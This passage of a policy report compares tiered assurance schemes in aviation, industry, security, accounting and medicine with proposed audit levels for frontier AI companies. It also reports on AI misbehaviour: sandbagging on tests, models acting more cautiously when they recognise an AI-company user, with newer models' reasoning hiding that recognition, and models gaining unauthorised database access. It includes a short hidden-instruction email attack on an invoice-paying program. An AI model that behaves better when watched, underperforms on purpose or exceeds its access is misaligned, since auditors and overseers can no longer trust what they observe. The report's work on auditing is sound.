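| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

NASA's Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 63 objectives at Level C, but the pattern is the same. Most of the growth in objectives comes between Levels D and C. Going from B to A adds only two objectives but twelve independent checks. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that a check is independent when whoever verifies an item did not produce it. The checker can still work for the same company.

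The tests also become more rigorous. For example, a program might suspend a payment if the claimant's income is above a limit and the claimant has no exemption. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program, which takes one test, using a claimant with a high income and no exemption. At Level B, tests must also make the whole condition true in one case and false in another, which takes two tests. Level A also requires tests showing that income and exemption can each change the result on their own, which takes three. The gap is much larger when a decision depends on a dozen conditions.

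#### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as those that shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often a system may fail dangerously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
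| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers work back from the risk the plant's owner will accept. If dangerous pressure builds up once every ten years, and the owner will accept one burst reactor in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

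For hardware, engineers can estimate the failure rate from records of how often components wear out. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so the standard prescribes methods instead. For example, it makes no recommendation about mathematical proof of the program at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. The required independence of the assessor also rises, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. A SIL 4 label on software therefore shows that its makers used demanding methods, but not necessarily that anyone measured a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

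#### IT security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The supplier states which threats the product protects against and in what environment, and a laboratory checks those claims at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At EAL1 the laboratory works mainly from the user guidance and a description of the product's functions. By EAL4 it also has the detailed design and the source code, and at EAL7 the supplier must provide mathematical proofs about the design. The laboratory also imitates more skilled and better-equipped attackers at higher levels.

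Like the levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits, Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) measure how closely a product was examined, not how secure it is. A simple product at EAL2 can be harder to break into than a complicated one at EAL4. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. The certificate was not false, because the evaluation had assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users, but it did not mean that Windows 2000 was safe on the open internet.

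#### Financial review

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. In an audit, which gives reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. In a review, which gives limited assurance, the accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together. This supports only the weaker conclusion that nothing has come to the accountant's attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. Companies listed on American stock exchanges need an audit of their annual accounts but only a review of their quarterly ones.

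If a firm's sales rose by 30 per cent, an accountant reviewing its accounts would ask why and consider whether the answer was plausible. An auditor would also select individual invoices and ask customers to confirm them. Both must be independent, but the auditor does more checking, and of different kinds. Within an audit, international standards also require more persuasive evidence for the items that are more likely to be wrong.

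The wording of the conclusion would transfer well to AI. An assessor who had read the welfare tool's test report and interviewed its engineers could give limited assurance, and one who had rerun the tests on fresh cases could give reasonable assurance. A buyer could tell from one sentence how much checking the assessor had done.

#### Medical regulation

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies to AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It sets out seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it and assesses the model's risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

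Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer would be, including how likely the harm is. The FDA works through two hypothetical cases:

- Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model alone makes the decision, and a mistake could leave someone without treatment, so both ratings are high and the model risk is high.
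- Drug B comes in vials that must hold the right volume. A model checks photographs of every vial, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high, but the measurements make the model's influence low. The model risk is medium.

The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list, including the model's structure and training data, plus further information. Performance criteria should also be stricter for these models, but the draft gives no numbers. Instead, the FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early. This suits unusual products, but an outsider could not tell from the draft how much evidence a given model needs.

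Under this scheme, the welfare tool's risk rating would depend on how much caseworkers relied on its flags. If they investigated every claim afresh, the tool's influence might be low and its risk medium. If they usually confirmed the flag, its influence and risk would both be high. The manufacturer of Drug B has a better safeguard than the department because the model's conclusion doesn't affect the measurement of a vial, whereas a flag may sway a caseworker who has already seen it.

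Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* reported that the framework was still a draft more than a year after companies' deadline to comment in April 2025. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes uncertainty about the agency's AI plans after its commissioner and its chief AI officer left. The principle behind the framework has support beyond the United States. In January 2026 the FDA published ten principles for AI in drug development, written with the European Medicines Agency, and one calls for validation and oversight in proportion to the model's risk.

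### How much testing can prove

For moderately rare failures, a framework can establish that a system is safe enough by requiring more tests at higher tiers. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

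An assessor who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

A tool can pass a large test and still cause serious harm. Suppose the welfare department worries that the tool might confuse two people's records, and the supplier finds no such case among 10,000 old claims. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if the department handles 100,000 claims a year, 30 people a year would be judged on somebody else's finances.

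Aviation's safety targets are far too strict to verify by testing. The limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, according to Rapita Systems. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing on a thousand computers at once would still take 342 years, and any change to the software could mean starting again.

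In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined ways to establish very low software failure rates without an impractical amount of testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to extrapolate from how quickly engineers find and fix faults, but that still takes too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they will fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving independence at the required level would itself take an impossible amount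 of testing.

This is why DO-178C relies heavily on requirements, reviews and independent checks. The numerical target applies to failures of the aircraft's systems. Engineers use it to decide how dangerous a software fault would be, but they do not try to measure the software against it.

### Why AI trials often count for less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use and that the system stays the same. AI systems often break all three assumptions.

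Suppose the supplier of the welfare tool tests it on 3,000 claims from 300 households, each of which sent in ten nearly identical monthly forms. If the tool treats a household's forms alike, the supplier has in effect run only 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

Test cases may also leave out the people most at risk. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* warns that testers often cannot collect enough data to cover every foreseeable use and uncommon situation. If 1 per cent of claimants have income from abroad, a test of 10,000 claims includes only about 100 of them. Even if the test finds no failures among those 100, the true failure rate for that group could still be 3 per cent.

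Small changes to an input can also produce large and unpredictable changes in a model's output, so success on one claim is weak evidence about a similar one. Some fraudsters will look for these weaknesses. Once they learn which answers avoid a flag, they will submit claims unlike those in the test, and the test results will overstate how much fraud the tool catches.

The system may also change. A supplier that retrains its model has a new system, and the earlier trials count as evidence for it only if there is good reason to think that retraining preserved the relevant behaviour. Even an unchanged model can perform worse if claimants' circumstances change.

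Aircraft engineers can often calculate what a program should have done, but evaluators have to compare the welfare tool's results with investigators' past decisions. If investigators are wrong in 1 case in 200, this comparison cannot show that the tool is wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Better trials can reduce several of these problems. The department could run the tool on live claims for a month without acting on its flags, and have investigators who haven't seen the flags judge the same claims. A typical month brings about 8,300 claims. If a type of failure never occurred among them, the trial would support an upper limit of roughly 1 in 2,800 on its rate. The department could also deliberately include more claims from small groups. Even with these changes, the results would not reliably predict how the tool will perform next year, when the fraudsters and the model may be different.

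### Whether process evidence lowers the failure rate

When testing can't provide enough evidence, higher tiers also require evidence about how the system was built. But a well-documented process may not produce a safer product. Holloway sorted the 71 objectives at Level A by their role in the argument for the software. Only 21 directly support the claim that the software is correct. Another 36 support confidence in that claim, for instance by showing that engineers track problems and control changes, and 14 provide context. A company could meet all 36 and still write software that fails as often as its competitors'.

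Nobody has a good measure of how much each DO-178C objective contributes to aviation software's good record, so the record is evidence for the standard as a whole but not for any particular objective. The standard gives almost no reasons for its requirements, and Holloway concludes that this makes it hard to know why aviation software has done so well or whether it will continue to.

Still, some process evidence can show things that tests cannot. The supplier's clean results apply to one version of the welfare tool, and only version records can show that the department has installed that version. Records of where the test cases came from can show whether the supplier had already used them to train the model. Both kinds of record support assumptions without which the result of the 3/*n* calculation would mean very little.

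Process evidence can also rule out faults that tests are unlikely to trigger. An independent reviewer might notice that the program matches claimants by surname and date of birth, and so could confuse two people who share both. Such a mix-up might be too rare to appear among 10,000 test claims.

However, an objective that is useful for one technology can be worthless for another. In an ordinary program, tests that run every statement reach parts that might otherwise hide mistakes. A typical neural network runs the same few lines of code for every input, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, so one test could cover every statement and reveal almost nothing about that behaviour. An AI framework that borrowed this objective from DO-178C would add testing work at its higher tiers without increasing confidence in the system.

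In the slides for *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* (2015), Holloway warns of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. Each additional requirement in a tiered framework should therefore come with a reason, either a failure it could reveal or an assumption it supports. The welfare tool's version records meet this standard, but a certificate showing that the supplier's staff attended an ethics course probably does not.

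### When the tier itself rests on thin evidence

Tiered evidence requirements are also circular, because an assessor needs evidence of a system's risk to choose the tier that sets the requirements. If the assessor wrongly puts a dangerous system in the lowest tier, nobody will carry out the checks that would expose the mistake.

Evidence requirements in aviation also depend on assigning software the right level. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, observe that DO-178C relies fundamentally on a separate safety process, which determines the software's level before the standard applies. DO-178C sets no objectives for Level E software, so it offers no protection if that process assigns Level E to software that should be at Level A.

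Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the software in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Because the software was doing what its requirements specified, checking it more thoroughly against them would not have exposed that assumption.

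Choosing a tier can take less evidence than approving a system. The welfare department can tell from its own procedures, without knowing an error rate, that its tool can lead to suspended payments. A tier based on the worst plausible effect therefore depends less on unknown numbers than one based on estimated harm. The 737 MAX shows that even a judgment of the worst effect may depend on an untested belief about how people will respond, which is another reason not to count human safeguards when choosing a tier.

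A minimum check for every system adds further protection. One respondent to NTIA called this "baseline plus", with a basic standard for everybody and additional obligations for riskier systems. Suppose a government has 200 systems in its lowest tier, ten of which belong in the highest, and a basic outside check costs £3,000 per system. If the checks find five of the ten, the government has spent £600,000, or £120,000 for each dangerous system found. That is good value if each one could do as much damage as the welfare tool, which would cost claimants an extra £1.8 million a year if caseworkers approved every flag. A government with far fewer misplaced systems might do better to check a random sample.

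The basic check can be short if it focuses on the facts that determine the tier: what the system is connected to, whose cases it handles and what happens after it produces a result. It should not repeat the supplier's questionnaire, since the same person would probably give the same answers.

Frameworks also need triggers for reclassification, like those Caputo and colleagues propose for advanced models. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for revalidation at regular intervals or after particular events. A large increase in the number of claims would be one such event for the welfare tool.

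Other triggers can come from routine records. The department expects caseworkers to clear 3,000 of the tool's 5,000 flags a year, or 60 per cent. If that share fell to 20 per cent, the tool might have become much more accurate, or staff might have stopped checking. To find out, the department could have an experienced investigator re-examine a random sample of the flags that caseworkers approved. It can do this only if somebody has kept count, so even the lowest tier should require basic records of what a system decides and how often people overrule it.

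## Assurance levels for audits of AI companies

Suppose the supplier built the welfare department's fraud tool on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. The department can test the tool on old claims, but it can't find out how the company trained the model, who could tamper with it, or when the company plans to change it. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine such companies on behalf of everyone who depends on them. They think an audit of a firm like the supplier is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

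The proposal covers companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident an auditor is in a conclusion about a company's safety and security.

### What auditors do at each level

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
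| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside | Written statements, list of key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs | Safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, with their training data and internal workings | Any process or decision, all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year |
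| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Several separate audit teams, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

At AAL-1, auditors send requests to one AI system and study its answers. They run private tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and can switch off the filters that block certain requests. They also read the documents the company provides and interview key staff. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

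AAL-1 auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic faults in safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They can miss abilities that take more skill to draw out, and they have little chance of finding a model that the company has not mentioned, because they take most of its statements at face value. AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in accounting, and some professions would not call it an audit.

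AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the audited model, and use interviews and decision records to check whether managers follow the written policies. A typical conclusion would be that the auditors reproduced the company's tests of the model's abilities and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. Auditors at this level can detect carelessness, cherry-picked results and basic security failures in the areas they examine. But they have to assume that those areas are typical and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

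At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything the company does. They monitor its models automatically and review major decisions as managers make them. They also track the company's use of computing power, which could let them rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. For example, if a company's chips could supply 100 million hours of computing in a quarter and verified records accounted for 94 million, auditors could rule out a secret training run that needed 20 million hours, but not one that needed 5 million. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment and corner-cutting, but not a very sophisticated deception in which the company has compromised the monitoring equipment.

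AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and auditors assume that the company will cheat if it can. They inspect sites without warning, test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could confirm whether a company had obeyed a restriction on training models for dangerous purposes, even if it had tried to evade the rule. They should detect fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards. They could still miss entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

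### High confidence in a bad result

The levels do not measure safety, so a buyer who compared only the levels could prefer a company whose AAL-3 audit found very poor safeguards to one whose AAL-1 audit found nothing wrong. Any summary of an audit therefore needs to give both the conclusion and the level.

Almost all the example conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* are favourable. Brundage and colleagues explain that auditors and companies would work together, so a company could fix problems before the auditor published the results. This makes systems safer, but a company that started with two minor faults could receive the same published conclusion as one that started with forty serious ones, even though the second is more likely to create new faults after the auditors leave. Auditors could show this difference by publishing the number and severity of the problems they first found.

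### Which companies need which level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For example, they suggest the most advanced developers could be companies that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best available.

The proposal only partly specifies which level of audit each risk requires. Higher levels are meant for cases where a mistaken audit would do more harm or where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, but the proposal sets no threshold for either. Aviation's DO-178C, by contrast, assigns a list of objectives to each software level. A regulator that adopted the AALs would have common terms for describing audits but would still have to decide when to require each level.

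As the method from the previous section shows, applying that rule would require knowing how often audits at each level miss serious problems. Moving from a $450,000 audit at AAL-1 to a $1 million audit at AAL-2 costs an extra $550,000. If this cut the chance of missing a serious problem from 10 to 5 per cent (percentages invented for illustration), it would pay for itself whenever the problem would cost more than $11 million. A fault in a model that thousands of businesses use could easily cost that much. But the AALs describe what kinds of problem auditors could miss, not how often they would miss them, so a regulator cannot do the calculation properly.

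Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, and would gain from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to be careful with the recommendation, though they are also among the few people with experience of the work.

### The readiness forecasts

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

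The forecast for AAL-1 was unlikely to be wrong, because early examples already existed. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had reviewed the report. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

The forecast for AAL-2 looks optimistic. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. The field had therefore missed one of the conditions for AAL-2, standard methods, by the end of the forecast period. Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, was set up to promote such audits, but in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage described plans for pilot projects rather than a regular auditing service. A company could have commissioned an AAL-2 audit in private, since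 AI companies do not always name their outside evaluators, but buyers and insurers could not rely on an audit they did not know about.

Auditors also disagree about what access they need. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless as none and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also wants an audit team to include an expert for every role on the development team, which would be difficult because there are few qualified auditors.

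Another obstacle is that models can behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported this effect in advanced models after changing only the user's apparent identity and keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer did. An auditor whom a model recognises may therefore see better behaviour than customers do, and Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said the field does not really know how to solve this. The problem is worst at AAL-1, where auditors judge a model almost entirely by its answers.

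AAL-3 is still mostly a proposal. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings, though the company could remove sensitive information. This would provide some of the access that AAL-3 requires. Embedded inspectors already work in large American banks and nuclear plants, and Brundage and colleagues see them as a simple way to monitor AI companies continuously. Chiodo objects that auditors who work and socialise with staff will find it hard to criticise them. Even if the first AAL-3 audit began in early 2027, it would take years to complete.

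### True findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about the part of a company they examined and still give readers a false picture of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

An audit of a company's public chatbot can be correct and still miss a more dangerous system. For example, an auditor might confirm that the chatbot refuses to help people break into computer networks, while the company's engineers use an unreleased version that has no such restriction and can run commands on the company's servers. AI companies often have many such versions, including research models, previews for business partners and models adapted for a single customer.

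A model can become more dangerous after an audit if the company changes the settings around it. For example, a filter might give each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. In the audit, it blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. A month later, the company raises the limit to 0.8 because customers complain that the filter blocks harmless questions. If only 900 of the harmful requests score above 0.8, the number that get through rises from 10 to 100, even though the model itself has not changed.

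Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. Suppose a company has one program that summarises emails and another that pays invoices on instruction. The email program does little harm on its own, because a fraudulent message can only produce a bad summary. The payment program is safe as long as its instructions come from an honest source. But if the company lets the first program instruct the second, a criminal can send an email with a hidden instruction to pay a false invoice. Separate audits could pass both programs and miss this risk. They can also overstate the risk, since strong controls can make a system safe even if the model inside it would be dangerous alone.

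A company can earn an auditor's praise for protecting its product and still have weak internal security. It might check every customer's identity, limit how many requests they can send and watch for abuse, but keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on a server from which hundreds of employees can copy files. A thief who takes the weights can run the model elsewhere without any of the product's protections. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

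These errors matter more as AI systems gain access to other computers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's AI law, notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Testing a model in isolation reveals little about such incidents, because they depend on what the company has connected the model to.

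Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid abstraction errors by combining evidence about a company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance. Auditors might find in hardware records a model missing from the company's list, or learn from interviews that managers often waive the release procedure. AAL-1 auditors cannot rule out most of these errors. AAL-2 auditors can rule out some changes of configuration by checking that customers get the audited version. At AAL-3, only a few well-defined errors remain possible.

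An audit with a narrow scope is still useful if its conclusion covers only what the auditor examined. The auditor of the chatbot could list the version, its settings and the dates of testing, and state that the audit excluded the company's internal models. The welfare department could then ask whether its supplier uses that version with those settings. It could not do this if the auditor had only said that the company's safeguards were effective.

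### When a finding should expire

Even a carefully worded audit conclusion can become false after the auditor leaves. If a company changes its settings twice a week and each change has a 1 per cent chance of making the conclusion false, the chance that at least one of the 52 changes in six months does so is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent. Over a year the chance rises to about 65 per cent, so an annual certificate would probably be wrong by the time it was renewed.

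Brundage and colleagues therefore want the frequency of checks to match how quickly the thing being checked can change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Events such as a training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger their own reviews. Software would continuously monitor settings and the behaviour of live systems, which can change at any moment.

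Each certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, including the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would require a new review. If one of those changes occurred, the certificate would automatically carry a warning or drop to a lower level until an auditor had completed the review. Without an automatic rule, the company would have to disclose that its own certificate was out of date, and it would have good commercial reasons to delay. Similarly, in aviation, an approved organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

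Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Accountants have financial thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should count. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse so often that buyers will learn to ignore the warnings. If it is too high, a company can make a series of small changes that add up to a very different system. One solution is to compare each new version with the one the auditor examined instead of with the previous version. In the filter example, a company that raised the limit from 0.5 to 0.8 in six steps of 0.05 would face the same review threshold as one that raised it all at once.

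An expiry rule should also let favourable findings lapse when their conditions change, but keep unfavourable ones in force until an auditor confirms that the company has corrected the problem. Otherwise, if an auditor reported that hundreds of employees could copy a company's model weights, the company could erase that finding by releasing a new model, without fixing the problem.

Evidence can also lose its value even if neither the company nor its model has changed. AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test was no longer useful, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

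These two faults push scores in opposite directions. Suppose every model has memorised 100 of the 500 tasks, and 50 of the others have checks that reject every correct solution. A model that can solve 70 per cent of new tasks would pass the 100 it remembers and 245 of the remaining 350 with working checks, for a score of 69 per cent. A model that can solve 50 per cent would score 55 per cent. The stronger model's score is close to its true ability only because the errors happen to cancel, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 14. A model that could solve every task would score only 90 per cent.

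Such faults could affect safety decisions as well as sales. If a framework bases its risk tiers on capability, a test that rejects correct answers could put a dangerous model in too low a tier. A certificate should therefore list the tests behind each finding, so that the finding lapses if experts discredit the test. To keep tests useful for longer, Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies promise not to train on an auditor's questions, and that the auditor add distinctive marker text to the test, which could later reveal whether a model had trained on it.

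Replacing a discredited test may be harder than withdrawing it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the American digital-rights organisation CDT, warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### What US rules require

The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The September agreement gave no deadlines, but in December the companies accepted several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

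| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan and schedule for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

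The minimum standards apply to the companies' own controls, not to the auditors' work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Neither account of the commitments mentions an assurance level, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring a small firm for a three-week test or by starting a multiyear investigation. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) writes of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, however, and would benefit from stricter rules.

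Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that SB 315 also includes rules on auditors' access, record keeping and publishing results. Developers must publish a safety framework, update it annually and report on new models before releasing them. The coalition's summary doesn't mention an assurance level for the audits.

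The access rules could still affect an audit's depth, because an auditor who can see internal records can do more than one who only tests the public product. But access does not show how much the auditor examined. The standard a company is audited against also matters, and Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations mostly require companies to have safety policies and contain few detailed standards for what those policies must achieve. An auditor could therefore be very confident that a company follows a weak policy. An annual audit is also better suited to checking governance than settings that change every week, unless Illinois adds reviews after major changes.

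Other states are first deciding who may conduct audits. According to the Transparency Coalition, California will keep a register of AI auditors and ban anyone not on it from offering audits, while working groups develop standards and procedures. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system. California's working groups could require auditors to state an assurance level in every report, which would take little effort and let readers compare audits by different firms.

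Public buyers can set their own requirements in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues suggest that government contracts specify the assurance level, the risks an audit must cover and the auditor's qualifications. The welfare department could require an AAL-1 audit of the exact model version behind its fraud tool, and a promise from the supplier to report any model change before it takes effect. The department would still need to run its own tests on benefit claims, because an auditor testing the model for hacking skills would be unlikely to notice that the tool confuses two claimants with the same name.

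## Combining several scores into one cautiously

The welfare department has to turn its audit reports and test results into one decision. Suppose an assessor scores the fraud tool from 0 to 1, where higher is better, on six dimensions: error rates, fairness, security, privacy, record-keeping and explanations. The tool gets 0.2 for explanations, because caseworkers can rarely tell why it flagged a claim, and 0.9 on everything else. A rival tool gets 0.7 on all six. Which tool ranks higher depends on the aggregation rule, which turns several scores into one.

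### Five aggregation rules

In the formulas below, s₁ to sₙ are the scores on *n* dimensions and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to 1. The results use equal weights of one-sixth.

| Rule | Formula | Welfare tool | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Weighted geometric mean | s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weakest score | min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
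| Floors | Average if every score is at least 0.5, otherwise fail | Fail | 0.70 |
| Average with an override | Average, but at most 0.3 if a critical score is below 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The welfare tool wins under the average. It also wins under the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, but by only 0.0004. The rival wins under the other three rules if the override counts explanations as critical. For any scores and weights, the geometric mean is never higher than the average or lower than the weakest score.

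*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), takes a weighted average of ten scores out of 100. An override caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. With equal weights, an agent that scored 95 on nine dimensions and 29.9 on security would get 30, but raising its security score to 30 would lift its total to 88.5. An agent that scored 95 on nine dimensions and zero for memory would get 85.5, because memory isn't one of the critical scores.

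Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a family of rules that attach weights to ranks instead of named dimensions, so the lowest score gets the same weight whichever dimension it comes from. Putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the weakest-score rule, equal weights give the average, and the weights can vary continuously between these two. If the lowest of the six scores had half the weight and the others a tenth each, the welfare tool would get 0.55. The rival scores higher than the welfare tool once the lowest score has more than two-sevenths of the weight. Gilda and Gilda don't insist on any one rule, but they object to the use of the plain average in frameworks that don't present it as a choice.

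### Compensation and monotonicity

A compensatory rule lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Under a non-compensatory rule, a poor result on any critical dimension limits the overall result (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025).

Methods of combining scores differ in how far high scores can make up for a low one. If the welfare tool's score for explanations fell from 0.2 to 0.1, raising each of the other five scores from 0.9 to 0.92 would keep the average the same. Keeping the geometric mean the same would require raising each to 1.03, which is off the scale. Under the weakest-score rule, no increase in the other scores would make up for the drop.

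Adding dimensions to a framework can make it look more thorough, but it also reduces the effect of each serious failure on the average. A system that scores 0 on one dimension and 1 on the rest averages 0.83 with six dimensions and 0.95 with twenty.

A scoring rule is monotonic if more risk never makes the result more favourable and better evidence never makes it less favourable. *AURA* (2025), a risk framework for AI agents, cites monotonicity as a reason for using a weighted sum. All five rules in the table meet the condition on risk, as long as no weight is negative. Whether they meet the condition on evidence depends on how the framework treats missing scores.

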